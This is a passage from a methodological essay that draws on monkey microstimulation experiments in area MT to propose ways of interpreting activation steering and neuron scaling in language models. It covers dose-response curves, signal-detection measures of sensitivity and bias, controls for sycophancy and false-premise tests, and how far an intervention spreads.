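They tested the formula by fitting it to some steering strengths and predicting the model's behaviour at others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take to make the persona's answer the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. These correlations are impressive for a formula with four fitted numbers, although a high correlation is easier to get when both quantities rise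 from near 0 to near 1.

Bigelow and colleagues focused on moderate steering strengths because the formula did not hold at large ones. They also considered only cases with two alternatives and built their vectors in only one way. In one model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

A further limitation, which matters more for interpreting scaling experiments, is that Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over many questions. They showed that steering and examples add up on average, but not that every question shifts by the same amount. For example, if half the questions start at log-odds of 3 and half at −3, the average probability is 50%. Adding 1 to every question raises the average only to 55%, because neither half started near 50%, where a change in log-odds affects probability most. A researcher who converted the averages back into log-odds would find a shift of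 0.2, a fifth of the true one.

### Strong steering and dose-response curves

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that, in a simplified language model, the probability of the concept a researcher steers towards rises along an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. Most individual words, however, become more likely at first and then less likely as probability shifts to a few others. A researcher who tracks a single word could therefore see the effect reverse while the concept's probability is still rising.

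They checked these predictions on eleven language models. To measure the presence of a concept such as joy or evil, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and had another model judge them. Most of the curves were S-shaped. In some of the exceptions, strong steering had made punctuation marks the most likely next tokens, so the output degenerated.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that in a standard transformer, extremely strong steering makes the output independent of the prompt. The model normalises its internal state before computing the logits, which limits the state's overall size, so a large enough steering vector leaves the evidence in the prompt with almost no effect. The constant shift can therefore describe only a middle range of steering strengths, which researchers have to find for each model.

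Measuring at a single strength causes problems even within this range. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents, which work through a task over several turns and can call tools. Researchers had summarised the difference by dividing the effect in the agent by the effect in chat at the same strength. Pinto instead measured the effects at many strengths and fitted an S-shaped curve for each setting. The midpoint of each curve is the strength that produces half the full effect, a standard measure in pharmacology, where researchers plot a drug's effect against its dose.

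When Pinto steered Qwen2.5-7B to induce a behaviour, the midpoint was 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent, so the agent needed less steering. At one strength, the effect in the agent was ten times the effect in chat, but at another it was 0.84 times the effect in chat. With Llama-3.1-8B, the agent needed more steering, with midpoints of 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent, and the effect in the agent ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 times the effect in chat. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the agent looked more sensitive than chat at some strengths and less sensitive at others.

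The ratio between the two curves depends on the strength at which they are compared, because both level off at nearly the same height. At low strengths, the curve that rises first can be several times as high as the other, but once both have levelled off the ratio is close to 1. Pinto recommends comparing midpoints instead, although one curve was not always an exact sideways shift of the other. He also excluded one case with an apparently large shift because the agent's output had collapsed before the fitted midpoint. A scaling study can take a similar precaution by measuring at many values of α and comparing the curves, since two models at α = 3 may be at quite different points on their curves.

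### Why scaling might behave differently

Bigelow and colleagues, Taimeskhanov and colleagues, and Pinto all added vectors to the model's state rather than scaling neurons, so their results do not establish that scaling shifts log-odds by a constant. The shift should often vary between prompts, because scaling changes each neuron's contribution in proportion to its activity on the prompt.

The same linear argument makes this precise. Let c be the total amount that the chosen neurons normally contribute to the log-odds of complying with a particular prompt. If the later layers respond linearly, then:

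log-odds after scaling = log-odds before scaling + (α − 1)c

Tripling the neurons' activations adds 1 to the log-odds on a prompt where c is 0.5, adds nothing where c is 0, and subtracts 1 where c is −0.5. A model could therefore become more compliant on some prompts and less compliant on others while the average effect stays small.

The equation also gives testable predictions. For each prompt, the log-odds should change linearly with α. Removing the neurons should lower the log-odds by c, half as much as tripling them raises it. If c tends to be larger on prompts where the model already leans towards complying, the curve will get steeper as well as shift sideways, and a change in slope needs a different interpretation from a sideways shift. Later layers are not really linear, so these predictions are most likely to hold when α is close to 1.

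### Drawing the curve for a scaling study

In the monkey experiment, the experimenters chose the motion strength, so they knew how difficult each trial was before the monkey answered. Most language-model tests have no equivalent control, so researchers usually have to use the unscaled model's behaviour to measure how close each decision is.

If the answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no", the unscaled log-odds are the difference between the two logits. Researchers can sort the prompts into bins by this difference, from firm refusals through close calls to near-certain compliance, and plot the average change in log-odds for each bin at each value of α. A constant shift would appear as a flat line. An effect confined to close calls would appear as a hump in the middle, and the reversal of a few firm refusals would appear as a large change at one end. Showing the spread within each bin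 also helps, because large changes in opposite directions can average to zero.

Free-text answers, such as a response to a false premise, have no single pair of tokens to compare. For these, researchers can sample the unscaled model many times on each prompt and count how often it complies. If it complies in 18 of 20 samples, adding half a count to each side gives log-odds of ln(18.5/2.5), or 2.0. If all 20 comply, the half counts keep the log-odds finite, at about 3.7. However, 20 samples cannot distinguish a prompt with 99% compliance from one with 99.9%, so the outermost bins will be crude.

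Using the same samples to sort the prompts and to measure the starting rate would create a false effect. If the model's true compliance rate on a prompt is 90%, it will comply in all 20 samples about 12% of the time, which puts the prompt in the bin for near-certain compliance. When researchers sample the prompt again with the neurons scaled, the model will probably comply less often, even if scaling did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by sorting the prompts with one set of samples and measuring the starting rate with a fresh set.

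Greedy decoding hides any shift that doesn't move the probability of "yes" across 50%. If scaling adds 1 to the log-odds of "yes" on every prompt, greedy decoding changes the answer only where the probability of "yes" started between 27% and 50%, so a uniform shift looks like an effect on close decisions alone. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that sampling can miss effects too, because a concept's probability can change a good deal and still be too low for the concept to appear in the samples. Reading the logits avoids both problems where the answer format allows it.

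Studies that use sampling should also report the temperature, the number by which the program divides the logits before converting them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, a shift of 1 in the model's log-odds becomes a shift of 2 in the log-odds of the sampled answers. Two laboratories could scale the same neurons by the same factor and report different effects only because they used different temperatures.

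For some behaviours, researchers could set the difficulty themselves, as Bigelow and colleagues did with the number of examples. In a sycophancy test, they could vary how many times the user objects, or how much evidence the prompt gives for the correct answer. They could then express the effect of scaling in units such as "equivalent to one more objection", which are easier to interpret and compare between models than a percentage-point slope.

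### What follows from a shift

A shift in the curve shows that the output of the stimulated or scaled neurons can influence the decision, but not that the decision normally depends on them. Newsome and colleagues noted that their own results do not require all, or even most, motion perception to depend on MT. They had deliberately chosen a stimulus that drove MT neurons strongly and gave other mechanisms little information.

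Whether the output affects the decision can also depend on how the animal solves the task. DeAngelis and Newsome stimulated 102 MT sites, all with strong direction tuning. In two of their three monkeys, the current had large effects at sites with weak tuning for binocular disparity and little or no effect at sites with strong disparity tuning, although disparity was irrelevant to the task. The third monkey showed no such pattern. DeAngelis and Newsome suggest that the animals used different strategies, and that two of them relied mainly on neurons with weak disparity tuning, even though the other neurons also carried the direction information the task required. This may also explain some of the sites where the 1990 experiment found no significant effect.

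The size of a shift partly reflects the strength of the intervention. In the monkey, it depends on how much activity the current adds, so "7.7% of the dots" doesn't measure how much the neurons normally contribute to the decision. Scaling may be more informative because it multiplies a contribution the neurons already make. If the linear approximation holds, α = 3 adds twice the normal contribution, so a shift of 1 in log-odds implies a normal contribution of 0.5. On a prompt where the unscaled model complies 95% of the time, its log-odds are about 3. Removing the neurons' contribution of 0.5 would only lower compliance to 92%, so the rest of the model largely determines the answer.

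## Telling a change in judgement from response bias and from damage

A monkey that answers "up" more often under stimulation may be receiving extra evidence of upward motion, favouring the "up" response however the dots move, or getting worse at telling up from down. Similarly, a language model that accepts more false premises after neuron scaling may be treating those premises as true, going along more readily with any question, or getting worse at telling true premises from false ones.

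### How each explanation changes the curve

The table uses the monkey from the earlier example of a psychometric curve. It shows how often the monkey answers "up" at three motion strengths, without stimulation and under each explanation, and its average percentage of correct answers at −10% and +10%.

| | "Up" at −10% | "Up" at zero | "Up" at +10% | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No current | 20% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
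| Evidence worth 10% more upward dots | 50% | 80% | 94% | 72% |
| An equally large leaning towards "up" | 50% | 80% | 94% | 72% |
| Sensitivity to motion halved | 33% | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Extra evidence and an equally large response bias produce identical curves. In the standard model of such decisions, the monkey answers "up" when its evidence for upward motion exceeds a threshold, so adding to the evidence on every trial has the same effect as lowering the threshold. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a sideways shift alone whether the current changed what the monkey saw or how it responded.

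Lower sensitivity instead flattens the curve and raises "up" answers on downward trials from 20% to 33%, even though the monkey has no preference for "up". A researcher who tested only downward motion would find more "up" answers under all three explanations.

To measure flattening, researchers add a term to the earlier regression:

x = b₀ + b₁C + b₂S + b₃CS

As before, b₂ measures the shift. The slope is b₁ without the current and b₁ + b₃ with it, so a negative b₃ means the current made the curve flatter.

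### Separating evidence from response

The simplest response bias, a fixed pull of the eyes towards one side, cannot explain the results of the 1990 experiment. The experimenters matched the two directions of motion to the neurons at each site, so the eye-movement target for the preferred direction was in a different place at different sites. A current that always drew the eyes to the left would have favoured the preferred direction at some sites and the null direction at others, but the effect favoured the preferred direction at almost every significant site. At any one site, however, each direction always had the same target, so current at an "up" site could still have encouraged upward eye movements without changing the motion that the monkey saw.

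Krug, Cicmil and colleagues (2013) removed this link between motion and eye movement in *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*. Two monkeys watched dots that appeared to form a transparent rotating cylinder. The front dots moved one way and the back dots the other, so every stimulus contained both leftward and rightward motion. Binocular disparity indicated which dots were in front, and therefore which way the cylinder was turning. The monkeys looked at one target for clockwise rotation and at the opposite target for counter-clockwise.

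Rightward motion means counter-clockwise rotation at the front of the cylinder and clockwise rotation at the back. In one monkey, stimulating a site that preferred rightward motion at near depths produced more counter-clockwise answers, while stimulating one that preferred rightward motion at far depths produced more clockwise answers. The two sites preferred the same motion but shifted the monkey's eye movements in opposite directions, which would not happen if the current only strengthened rightward motion or drew the eyes to the right.

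Over all 48 sites, the median shift was 0.38 of the monkey's discrimination threshold, and its size was almost the same for the two directions of rotation. Only nine of the sites preferred far depths, which limits the evidence for the reversal. Krug and colleagues did not stimulate any sites without a depth preference, so they could not rule out a small effect at such sites, for example if the brain assigns motion to the front surface by default.

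The 2003 experiment provides a different kind of evidence because it measured response times. Two monkeys answered as soon as they were ready, with a current of 5 microamperes on half the trials. The current slowed choices of the null direction by 44 milliseconds in one monkey and 58 in the other, and sped up choices of the preferred direction by 39 and 37 milliseconds. The monkeys chose the null direction on about a third of stimulated trials, and their slower responses show that the current affected the decision even when it did not change the answer. Researchers had suspected that it might override the decision on some trials and do nothing on the others, but in that case the null choices would have taken the usual time.

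The experimenters explained both effects with an accumulation model, in which the brain adds up the difference in activity between neurons that prefer opposite directions and decides when the total reaches either of two bounds. Extra "up" activity makes the total reach the "up" bound sooner and the "down" bound later. The change in response times was equivalent to 11.6% of the dots in one monkey and 17.4% in the other, while the change in choices was equivalent to 13.7% and 27.7%. The two measures agree fairly well in the first monkey and less well in the second.

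Response times alone do not rule out a response bias, because a monkey that already leans towards one answer will also give that answer sooner and the other one later. But the experimenters stimulated on a random half of the trials, so the monkeys could not prepare such a bias in advance, and the current itself would have had to produce it.

### Confidence and reward

Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues tested whether the current also changed how sure the monkeys were (*Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, 2014). They stimulated 63 sites in MT and the neighbouring area MST with 5 to 10 microamperes. On half the trials, a third target appeared after the dots had gone. A monkey that looked at it got a smaller but guaranteed drink, rather than risk getting nothing for a wrong answer. The monkeys took this "sure bet" most often when the motion was weak.

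Fetsch and colleagues found that, with the current on, monkeys took the sure bet less often when the dots moved in the preferred direction and more often when they moved in the null direction. The whole sure-bet curve had moved sideways, and across sites the size of this movement correlated strongly with the shift in choices (r = 0.87). This pattern fits neither response bias nor confusion. If the current had pushed the eyes towards a target without changing the evidence, the monkeys' confidence should have depended on the dots alone. If it had confused them, they should have taken the sure bet more often at every motion strength. In 42 control sessions, adding real moving dots instead of current had largely the same effects as the current.

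This is the best evidence that low currents in these areas change the evidence and not just the response. However, Fetsch and colleagues could not rule out that the monkeys detected the current, although the monkeys did not use it to correct their answers. The monkeys also developed a bias against the stimulated direction on all trials, which offset some of the errors the current caused. The trials without current therefore did not show the monkeys' undisturbed behaviour. A language model with fixed weights does not carry such an adjustment from one prompt to the next, so its answers without scaling are a cleaner baseline.

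In *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions*, Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues (2015) used the rotating cylinder again and offered larger drinks after a run of correct answers. At 28 sites where the current shifted choices towards the preferred rotation, the median shift was 0.88 of the discrimination threshold when the available reward was small and 0.67 when it was large.

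They interpreted this using two quantities from the accumulation model, k (the sensitivity to the visual signal) and B (the distance to the bounds). A higher k strengthens the signal from the cylinder but not the one from the current, so the shift gets smaller. A change in B affects both signals equally, so the shift stays the same. In the fitted model, larger rewards raised k by 38% in one monkey and 80% in the other, and lowered B by 21% and 38%.

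A fixed push towards one response fits these numbers poorly. In this model, the curve's steepness depends on k times B, which rose by only about 10% in each monkey. The shift caused by a fixed push should therefore have shrunk by about a tenth, but the median shift shrank by about a quarter.

The monkeys might also have noticed the current and resisted it harder when the reward was larger. To test this, Cicmil and colleagues replaced the current with extra disparity in the cylinder and made the added disparity obvious by turning the dots from black to white. Even after 45,000 practice trials, the one monkey they tested showed no significant effect of reward on the shift. The main experiment had a weakness because reward depended on recent performance, so better concentration could in principle have led to both larger rewards and smaller shifts. They found that slow changes in performance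 did not explain the result, but they had not assigned the rewards at random.

### Flatter curves and stronger currents

Even low currents reduced the monkeys' ability to tell the directions apart. Fetsch and colleagues found that the slope of the psychometric curve fell by 17% on stimulated trials. In the 2003 response-time experiment, the fitted slopes fell by about 16% in one monkey and 28% in the other. These losses are modest compared with the shifts, but they show that an intervention can change the evidence and do some damage at the same time.

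At eight sites in one monkey, Fetsch and colleagues raised the current from 7.5 to 75 microamperes, which probably activated neurons with many different preferred directions. The choice curve became clearly flatter. The monkey also took the sure bet more often, on 49% of stimulated trials compared with 45% of the others, mainly because it was less confident about strong motion. The sure-bet curve widened, whereas a low current would have shifted it sideways.

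In *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2022) applied 20 or 40 microamperes to MSTd, the upper part of MST, whose neurons respond to the large patterns of motion an animal sees as it moves. Two monkeys judged which way such patterns were rotating or drifting. In the rotation task, the current produced a significant shift in their choices in 43% of cases for spirals and 53% for pure rotations. Only about two-thirds of these shifts were in the direction the neurons preferred. The percentage of correct answers fell by 4% to 10%, depending on the task.

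Li and colleagues suggest that the current spread to neighbouring neurons with other preferences and so added noise. Other possible causes they list include distraction by the current and stimulation of nerve fibres passing through the area. A fall in correct answers is an imperfect measure of lost sensitivity, because a sideways shift also makes a monkey less accurate. In the table above, the shift alone lowers accuracy by eight percentage points. Li and colleagues show example curves that became flatter, but their totals for all sites combine any flattening with the effect of shifts.

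### Sensitivity and criterion in language models

Language-model tests often have only two kinds of item, such as true and false premises, so researchers cannot draw a full psychometric curve. Signal detection theory offers a substitute. It describes performance with two numbers: sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well the model separates the two kinds of item, and the criterion, c, which measures its leaning towards one response. Let H be the proportion of true premises that a model accepts, meaning that it answers the question without disputing the premise, and let F be the proportion of false premises that it accepts. Then:

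d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model that accepts true and false premises equally often has a d′ of 0. With these definitions, a negative c means the model leans towards accepting premises.

Suppose that scaling raises a model's acceptance of false premises from 30% to 55%. The table gives two possible results for the true premises.

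| | True premises accepted | False premises accepted | d′ | c | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before scaling | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 80% |
| After scaling: response bias | 97% | 55% | 1.76 | −1.00 | 71% |
| After scaling: lost discrimination | 80% | 55% | 0.72 | −0.48 | 62.5% |

If the model now accepts 97% of true premises, it still separates them from false ones almost as well as before, but its bias has shifted strongly toward accepting both. If it accepts only 80%, its d′ has fallen by more than half. The false-premise score is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart if a study reports only that score.

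A fall in accuracy does not distinguish response bias from damage, because both can cause it. Models with similar accuracy can also err in opposite directions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested whether models call a software tool when they should. Two of the models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had average accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when the task required it, while Phi called it on most examples, including many that did not need it.

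Estimating d′ takes a fair number of questions. With 100 true and 100 false premises, the 95% margin of error on the change from 1.81 to 1.76 would be about ±0.7, too wide to rule out a substantial loss. FalseQA's 2,365 pairs would reduce it to about ±0.14. The true-premise questions already exist, so the missing half of the measurement would take little work to collect.

The formula for d′ also assumes that the model's evidence varies equally for both kinds of item. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models over 168,000 trials and found unequal variances in all of them. When variances are unequal, a change of criterion alone can change the calculated d′. Suppose the ratio of the two spreads is 0.6, which is within Cacioli's range for instruction-trained models. A change of criterion could then move a model from a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of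 30% to about 95% and 55%. Its calculated d′ would fall from 1.81 to 1.55, although it had lost no ability to discriminate.

The AUC is a safer measure in such cases. Here, it is the probability that the model's log-odds of accepting are higher for a randomly chosen true premise than for a randomly chosen false one, so it does not depend on the model's criterion. But it may depend on the sampling temperature, since Cacioli found that raising the temperature changed both the AUC and the criterion. Researchers should therefore keep the temperature fixed when they compare scaled and unscaled answers.

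A low d′ shows that the model's answers no longer separate the items well, but the model may still contain the information needed to separate them. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes on the models' activations separated the two groups well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in reverse. A response bias cannot produce such a reversal, because it moves all the answers in the same direction. If scaling lowers d′, researchers could probe the scaled model to see whether it still represents which premises are false.

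### Separating belief from willingness to go along

Signal detection theory can distinguish damage from altered evidence and response bias, but it cannot distinguish those two from each other. If scaling slightly raised the plausibility that the model assigned to every premise, c would fall and d′ would stay the same, just as they would if scaling lowered the model's threshold for accepting a premise. Language-model researchers therefore need their own versions of the tests that neuroscientists used.

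Changing the wording of a question serves much the same purpose as moving the eye-movement targets. Dong and colleagues asked whether using a tool was wise, so "yes" meant that the model should act. They then reversed the question by asking, for instance, whether using the tool was a mistake, so "no" meant that it should act. Reluctance to act raises the amount of evidence the model needs to answer in favour of acting under both wordings, whereas a bias toward the word "no" raises it under the original wording and lowers it under the reversed one.

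Dong and colleagues measured the evidence for acting on a scale from −3 to +3, and estimated the point at which each model became more likely to act than not. Suppose this point is 3.5 under the original wording and −2.5 under the reversed one. The average, 0.5, is the model's reluctance to act, and half the difference, 3, is its preference for "no". In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance was mostly a preference for "no". The other 12 were still reluctant after this correction.

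The same problem affected Dong and colleagues' interventions. They steered models towards acting, then trained four models to imitate their own steered versions. Sensitivity hardly changed in the retrained models, whose AUC on other tests stayed within 0.02 of its original value. But most of the change on the yes-or-no questions used in training reversed when "yes" meant not acting, so the models had mainly acquired a preference for "yes" rather than a greater willingness to act. On two tests without a yes-or-no answer, they became more willing to act than models trained only to favour "yes", so the intervention had some effect beyond favouring that word.

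Suppose a scaled model accepts a false premise, such as a question about the colour of a cat's feathers. A researcher could also ask it directly whether cats have feathers, and whether it is a mistake to think that they do. If scaling has changed the model's judgement of the premise, the model should answer both questions wrongly. A preference for "yes" would produce a wrong answer only to the first. If the model answers both correctly but still describes the feathers in answer to the original question, it has become more willing to go along with a premise that it can recognise as false.

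An option to decline could serve as the sure bet. Researchers could tell the model that it scores one point for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one and half a point for passing, then see whether scaling neurons changes which prompts it passes on. This test is only loosely comparable to the one with monkeys, because the monkeys had learned over thousands of trials what each choice was worth, while the model is only told the points and may be imitating how people talk about uncertainty.

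### Counting changes of answer in both directions

The sycophancy test in the H-Neurons study is one-sided in the same way as its false-premise test. Gao and colleagues count only changes from right to wrong, not how often the model abandons a wrong answer. When a model starts to abandon more correct answers, it may have become more deferential, or its answers may have become less stable.

The first step is to treat both kinds of change as a signal-detection problem. Suppose that before scaling, a model abandons 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones when the user objects, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. After scaling, it abandons 35% of its right answers. If it also abandons 76% of its wrong answers, d′ is unchanged and the model has become more likely to revise any answer. If it abandons only 50% of them, d′ falls to about 0.4, and the model has become worse at recognising which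 answers need revising. When counting abandoned wrong answers, researchers should include changes to another wrong answer as well as changes to the right one.

A model that is more likely to revise any answer could still be either deferential or unstable. The remaining control is a neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the final answer. A deferential model would change its answer mainly when the user objects, while an unstable model would also change it after the neutral request. This control matters because Gao and colleagues sampled the open-ended answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would probably change without any objection. If scaling makes the model's probabilities less concentrated on one answer, these random changes will become more common, and the study would count them as sycophancy.

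### Effects that reverse at large α

The dips and reversals in some of the H-Neurons curves may be signs of damage. Gao and colleagues attribute them to the model being pushed outside its usual range, which is plausible, but they do not test this. If tripling the activations disturbs the model enough to lower compliance on some tests, the same disturbance could be raising it on others.

Damage would not push all four compliance rates in the same direction. A badly damaged model might stop correcting false premises, which would raise its compliance rate on FalseQA. But random answers on the multiple-choice test with misleading passages would lower the rate of any model that usually follows the passage. Incoherent replies to harmful requests would also lower the compliance rate on that test, because they contain nothing harmful. Compliance generally rose on all four tests, so damage alone is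 an unlikely explanation for the overall result. It is a more likely explanation for a curve that rises and then falls.

The sycophancy curve of Gemma-3-4B has this shape. Its later fall could mean that the model had become less deferential, or that it was giving fewer correct answers to begin with. If the compliance rate is a proportion of all questions, a model with fewer correct answers has fewer to abandon. If it is a proportion of the initially correct answers, those that remain are probably the easier ones, which the model is less likely to give up. Reporting the accuracy of the first answers at each α would help separate these explanations. Changes in either direction can lower accuracy. In a re-test by Cavus and colleagues, it fell slightly both when they removed the selected neurons and when they doubled those neurons' activations.

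The test of harmful requests has 390 questions, so if the model answers each once and complies about half the time, the standard error of its compliance rate is about 2.5 percentage points. The average slope for the smaller models is only about three points per unit of α, so chance alone could easily produce a dip between neighbouring values.

Reversals can also occur without chance or damage. In the linear formula from the previous section, scaling adds (α − 1)c to the log-odds of complying, where c is the neurons' normal contribution on a given prompt, not the criterion. If c is positive on prompts that the model narrowly refuses, moderate amplification will make it comply with them. If c is negative on prompts that the model complies with more firmly, stronger amplification will make it refuse those. The average compliance rate would then rise and fall, even though the log-odds on each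 prompt changed linearly with α.

Measuring d′ and the criterion at each value of α would help show where damage begins. Suppose the model leans further towards accepting premises as α rises from 1 to 2 while d′ stays at about 1.8, and d′ then drops to 0.7 at α = 3. The results up to α = 2 would point to a change in response bias or in the evidence used for the judgement. At α = 3, a higher acceptance rate for false premises would partly reflect the model's reduced ability to tell them from true ones, even if the compliance curve kept rising smoothly.

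## Finding out what else the intervention reached

Even when an intervention changes answers in the expected direction, the change may come through neurons the researchers never meant to affect. Neuroscientists could not see which cells their current had activated, so they had to rely on indirect evidence. Researchers who scale neurons in a language model know exactly which ones they changed, but not what those changes did to the rest of the model.

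### How far the current spreads

The current makes nearby neurons fire, and it can also trigger signals in axons that pass near the electrode tip. Axons are the output fibres of neurons, and the cell bodies they come from may be far from the tip. These signals can then excite other neurons across synapses, the junctions between cells.

The radius of 85 micrometres that Newsome and colleagues cited for their current covers only direct activation. It came from a 1968 study by Stoney and colleagues, who thought that a stronger current activated a larger ball of cells around the electrode tip. Later imaging showed instead that the active cells were sparse and scattered, some far from the electrode. In 2009 Histed and colleagues proposed that a stronger current activates a larger proportion of the cells in a region without enlarging the region.

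In *Stoney vs Histed*, Kumaravelu, Sombeck and colleagues (2022) simulated a column of cortex with realistically shaped neurons and found that both accounts were partly right. Single pulses never activated cell bodies directly, but triggered signals in axons that travelled backwards to the cell bodies. A stronger current triggered signals over a larger volume, as Stoney and colleagues had proposed. But the activated cell bodies occupied about the same volume at every current and only became denser as the current rose, as Histed and colleagues had proposed. If the simulation is right, 85 micrometres describes where the signals start rather than where the active neurons are, and lowering the current would activate fewer neurons without confining them to a smaller region.

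Spread through synapses is harder to estimate. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* (2023) explains that this spread becomes prominent when pulses follow each other quickly, because each pulse adds to the excitation left by the one before. The MT experiments used 200 pulses a second, or one every 5 milliseconds. In the recordings by Yun and colleagues, the inhibition after a single pulse lasted up to 150 milliseconds. At the MT rate, 30 pulses would arrive in that time, so adding up the effects of single pulses is unlikely to predict the effect of a train of pulses.

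Precise control over which cells respond directly does not prevent this spread. *Learning in a sensory cortical microstimulation task* (2023) used light instead of current in mice, and only neurons with a light-sensitive protein could respond to it directly. Some neurons without the protein responded too, presumably because the neurons with it had excited them. A single neuron often has no visible effect on its neighbours, though. *The Effect of Single Pyramidal Neuron Firing* (2018) made one neuron at a time fire in the visual cortex of mice. Only 4 of 19 neurons in anaesthetised mice, and 5 of 14 in awake ones, significantly influenced any of the roughly 50 to 60 labelled cells in view. How far activity spreads probably depends on how many neurons fire together.

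People can sometimes report the effects of the current's spread themselves. Cicmil and Krug describe patients who saw a spot of light when researchers stimulated their primary visual cortex. With a much stronger current, some saw a second spot, mirrored across the horizontal midline of the visual field. One interpretation is that the current had reached neighbouring cortex that represents the other side of that line.

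### Checking the spread in area MT

Newsome and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know exactly which neurons they had stimulated. They had measured preferred directions only along the electrode's path, so they could not tell how these changed 50 micrometres to the left or right. They thought the current had almost certainly reached other columns in some experiments. But two checks suggested that its effect on the monkey's choices was local.

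The first check used an electrode track along which the neurons' preferred direction abruptly reversed. Stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart, one on each side of the reversal, pushed the monkey's choices in opposite directions. If the current had activated both columns equally at either site, the two sites should have had the same effect. This result comes from a single track, but it would be hard to produce by chance.

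For the other check, they placed the dots outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons responded to. The effect was then much weaker or absent. If signals about direction had spread widely through MT, some would have reached the neurons responding to the dots and changed the monkey's choices. The check could not detect spread to neurons that did not influence the decision.

Both checks measured the net effect on choices, so they do not rule out scattered activation. Newsome and colleagues suggested one reason scatter might do little harm. In primary visual cortex, fibres link columns that prefer the same orientation. If MT has similar links between columns that prefer the same direction, signals that spread across synapses would tend to reinforce the effect of the current rather than blur it.

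The results were interpretable because most of the affected neurons probably preferred similar directions. In a region without columns, the same current might have excited as many "up" neurons as "down" neurons. The monkey's choices might have stayed the same even if every neuron it excited mattered to the decision.

### Sites tuned to both direction and depth

Neighbouring neurons can share one preference and differ in another. DeAngelis and Newsome found that, in two of the monkeys, the current changed direction judgements less at sites with strong tuning for binocular disparity. The strength of this tuning accounted for 48% of the variation in the current's effect between sites in one monkey and 27% in the other.

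Stimulating sites with strong disparity tuning had very little effect on direction judgements. One of these two monkeys also took part in an experiment on depth judgements, where the pattern was reversed. Stimulating strongly tuned sites had large effects, while stimulating weakly tuned sites had little or none. A researcher who tested only direction judgements might therefore wrongly conclude that the current did very little at the strongly tuned sites.

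The effect could also depend on the stimulus. At one site, the current shifted choices by the equivalent of 17% of the dots when the dots appeared at the depth the neurons preferred. When DeAngelis and Newsome moved the dots to another depth, the shift disappeared. When they moved the dots back, the shift returned to 17%.

Across the 65 sites where stimulation had a significant effect at one depth or the other, the effect tended to depend more on the depth of the dots at sites with stronger disparity tuning, though the correlation was modest (0.37). DeAngelis and Newsome had chosen sites where the preferred direction was constant, which made the effects on direction easier to interpret. They had not required a constant preferred disparity, and they suspected that the current had sometimes reached both neurons that preferred near depths and neurons that preferred far ones.

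### What a scaled neuron can affect

One advantage of scaling over microstimulation is that it has no equivalent of stray current. If a researcher triples the activation of neuron 1,204, neuron 1,205 in the same layer keeps its original activation at that token. But a layer has no equivalent of cortical columns, so a researcher cannot assume that the neurons in a selected group all do the same thing.

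A neuron may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features of the text, as *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes. Suppose a neuron is active both when a user states something false and when a text lists dates. Tripling its activation might make the model accept more false premises and give worse answers about history. A test of false premises would detect only the first effect, just as the direction task could miss an effect on depth.

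The TriviaQA scores that Gao and colleagues used when choosing their neurons give only limited protection against this. The scores cover one kind of task, and only the effect of suppressing neurons. Tripling a neuron's activation may still do damage even if the model performs well without that neuron.

A small change at one token can affect a whole answer. The scaled neuron's output enters the residual stream, which feeds every later layer, and the output does not weaken with distance. Attention can carry the change to later positions in the text. If the change leads the model to generate a different word, that word also becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

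Researchers could adapt the visual-field check to test where in the text the neurons have their effect. The H-Neurons were selected using their activity on answer tokens, so one run could scale them only while the model generates its answer, and a second run only while it processes an unrelated passage earlier in the prompt. If compliance rose just as much in the second run, the effect would not depend on what these neurons do during an answer.

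### Neurons that change confidence

Scaling can change how often a model gives an answer without changing which answer it favours. Before computing the logits, a language model divides its final state by a measure of that state's overall size. Making one part of the state larger therefore shrinks every other part after this normalisation.

Stolfo and colleagues studied "entropy neurons", which affect the output mainly through the final normalisation. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities across tokens. In GPT-2 Small, whose state is a list of 768 numbers, they found about a dozen directions with almost no direct effect on the logits. Entropy neurons in the last layer add to the state almost entirely along these directions. When they make the state longer, normalisation shrinks all the logits together.

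For example, suppose the part of the final state that determines the logits has length 6, and an entropy neuron adds a part of length 8 at right angles to it. The whole state then has length √(36 + 64) = 10. If normalisation scales this to 1, the part that determines the logits has length 0.6. Tripling the neuron's activation makes its part 24 long and the whole state about 24.7, so after normalisation the part that determines the logits has length 0.24. Log-odds of 2 between two tokens would fall to about 0.8, lowering the probability of the favoured token from 88% to 69%. Log-odds of −2 would rise to about −0.8, raising a probability of 12% to 31%.

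This is the same as raising the sampling temperature. It flattens the curve instead of shifting it sideways, so compliance rises on prompts the model usually refuses and falls on prompts it usually complies with. A cautious model could comply with harmful requests more often after scaling even if the scaled neurons had nothing to do with harm.

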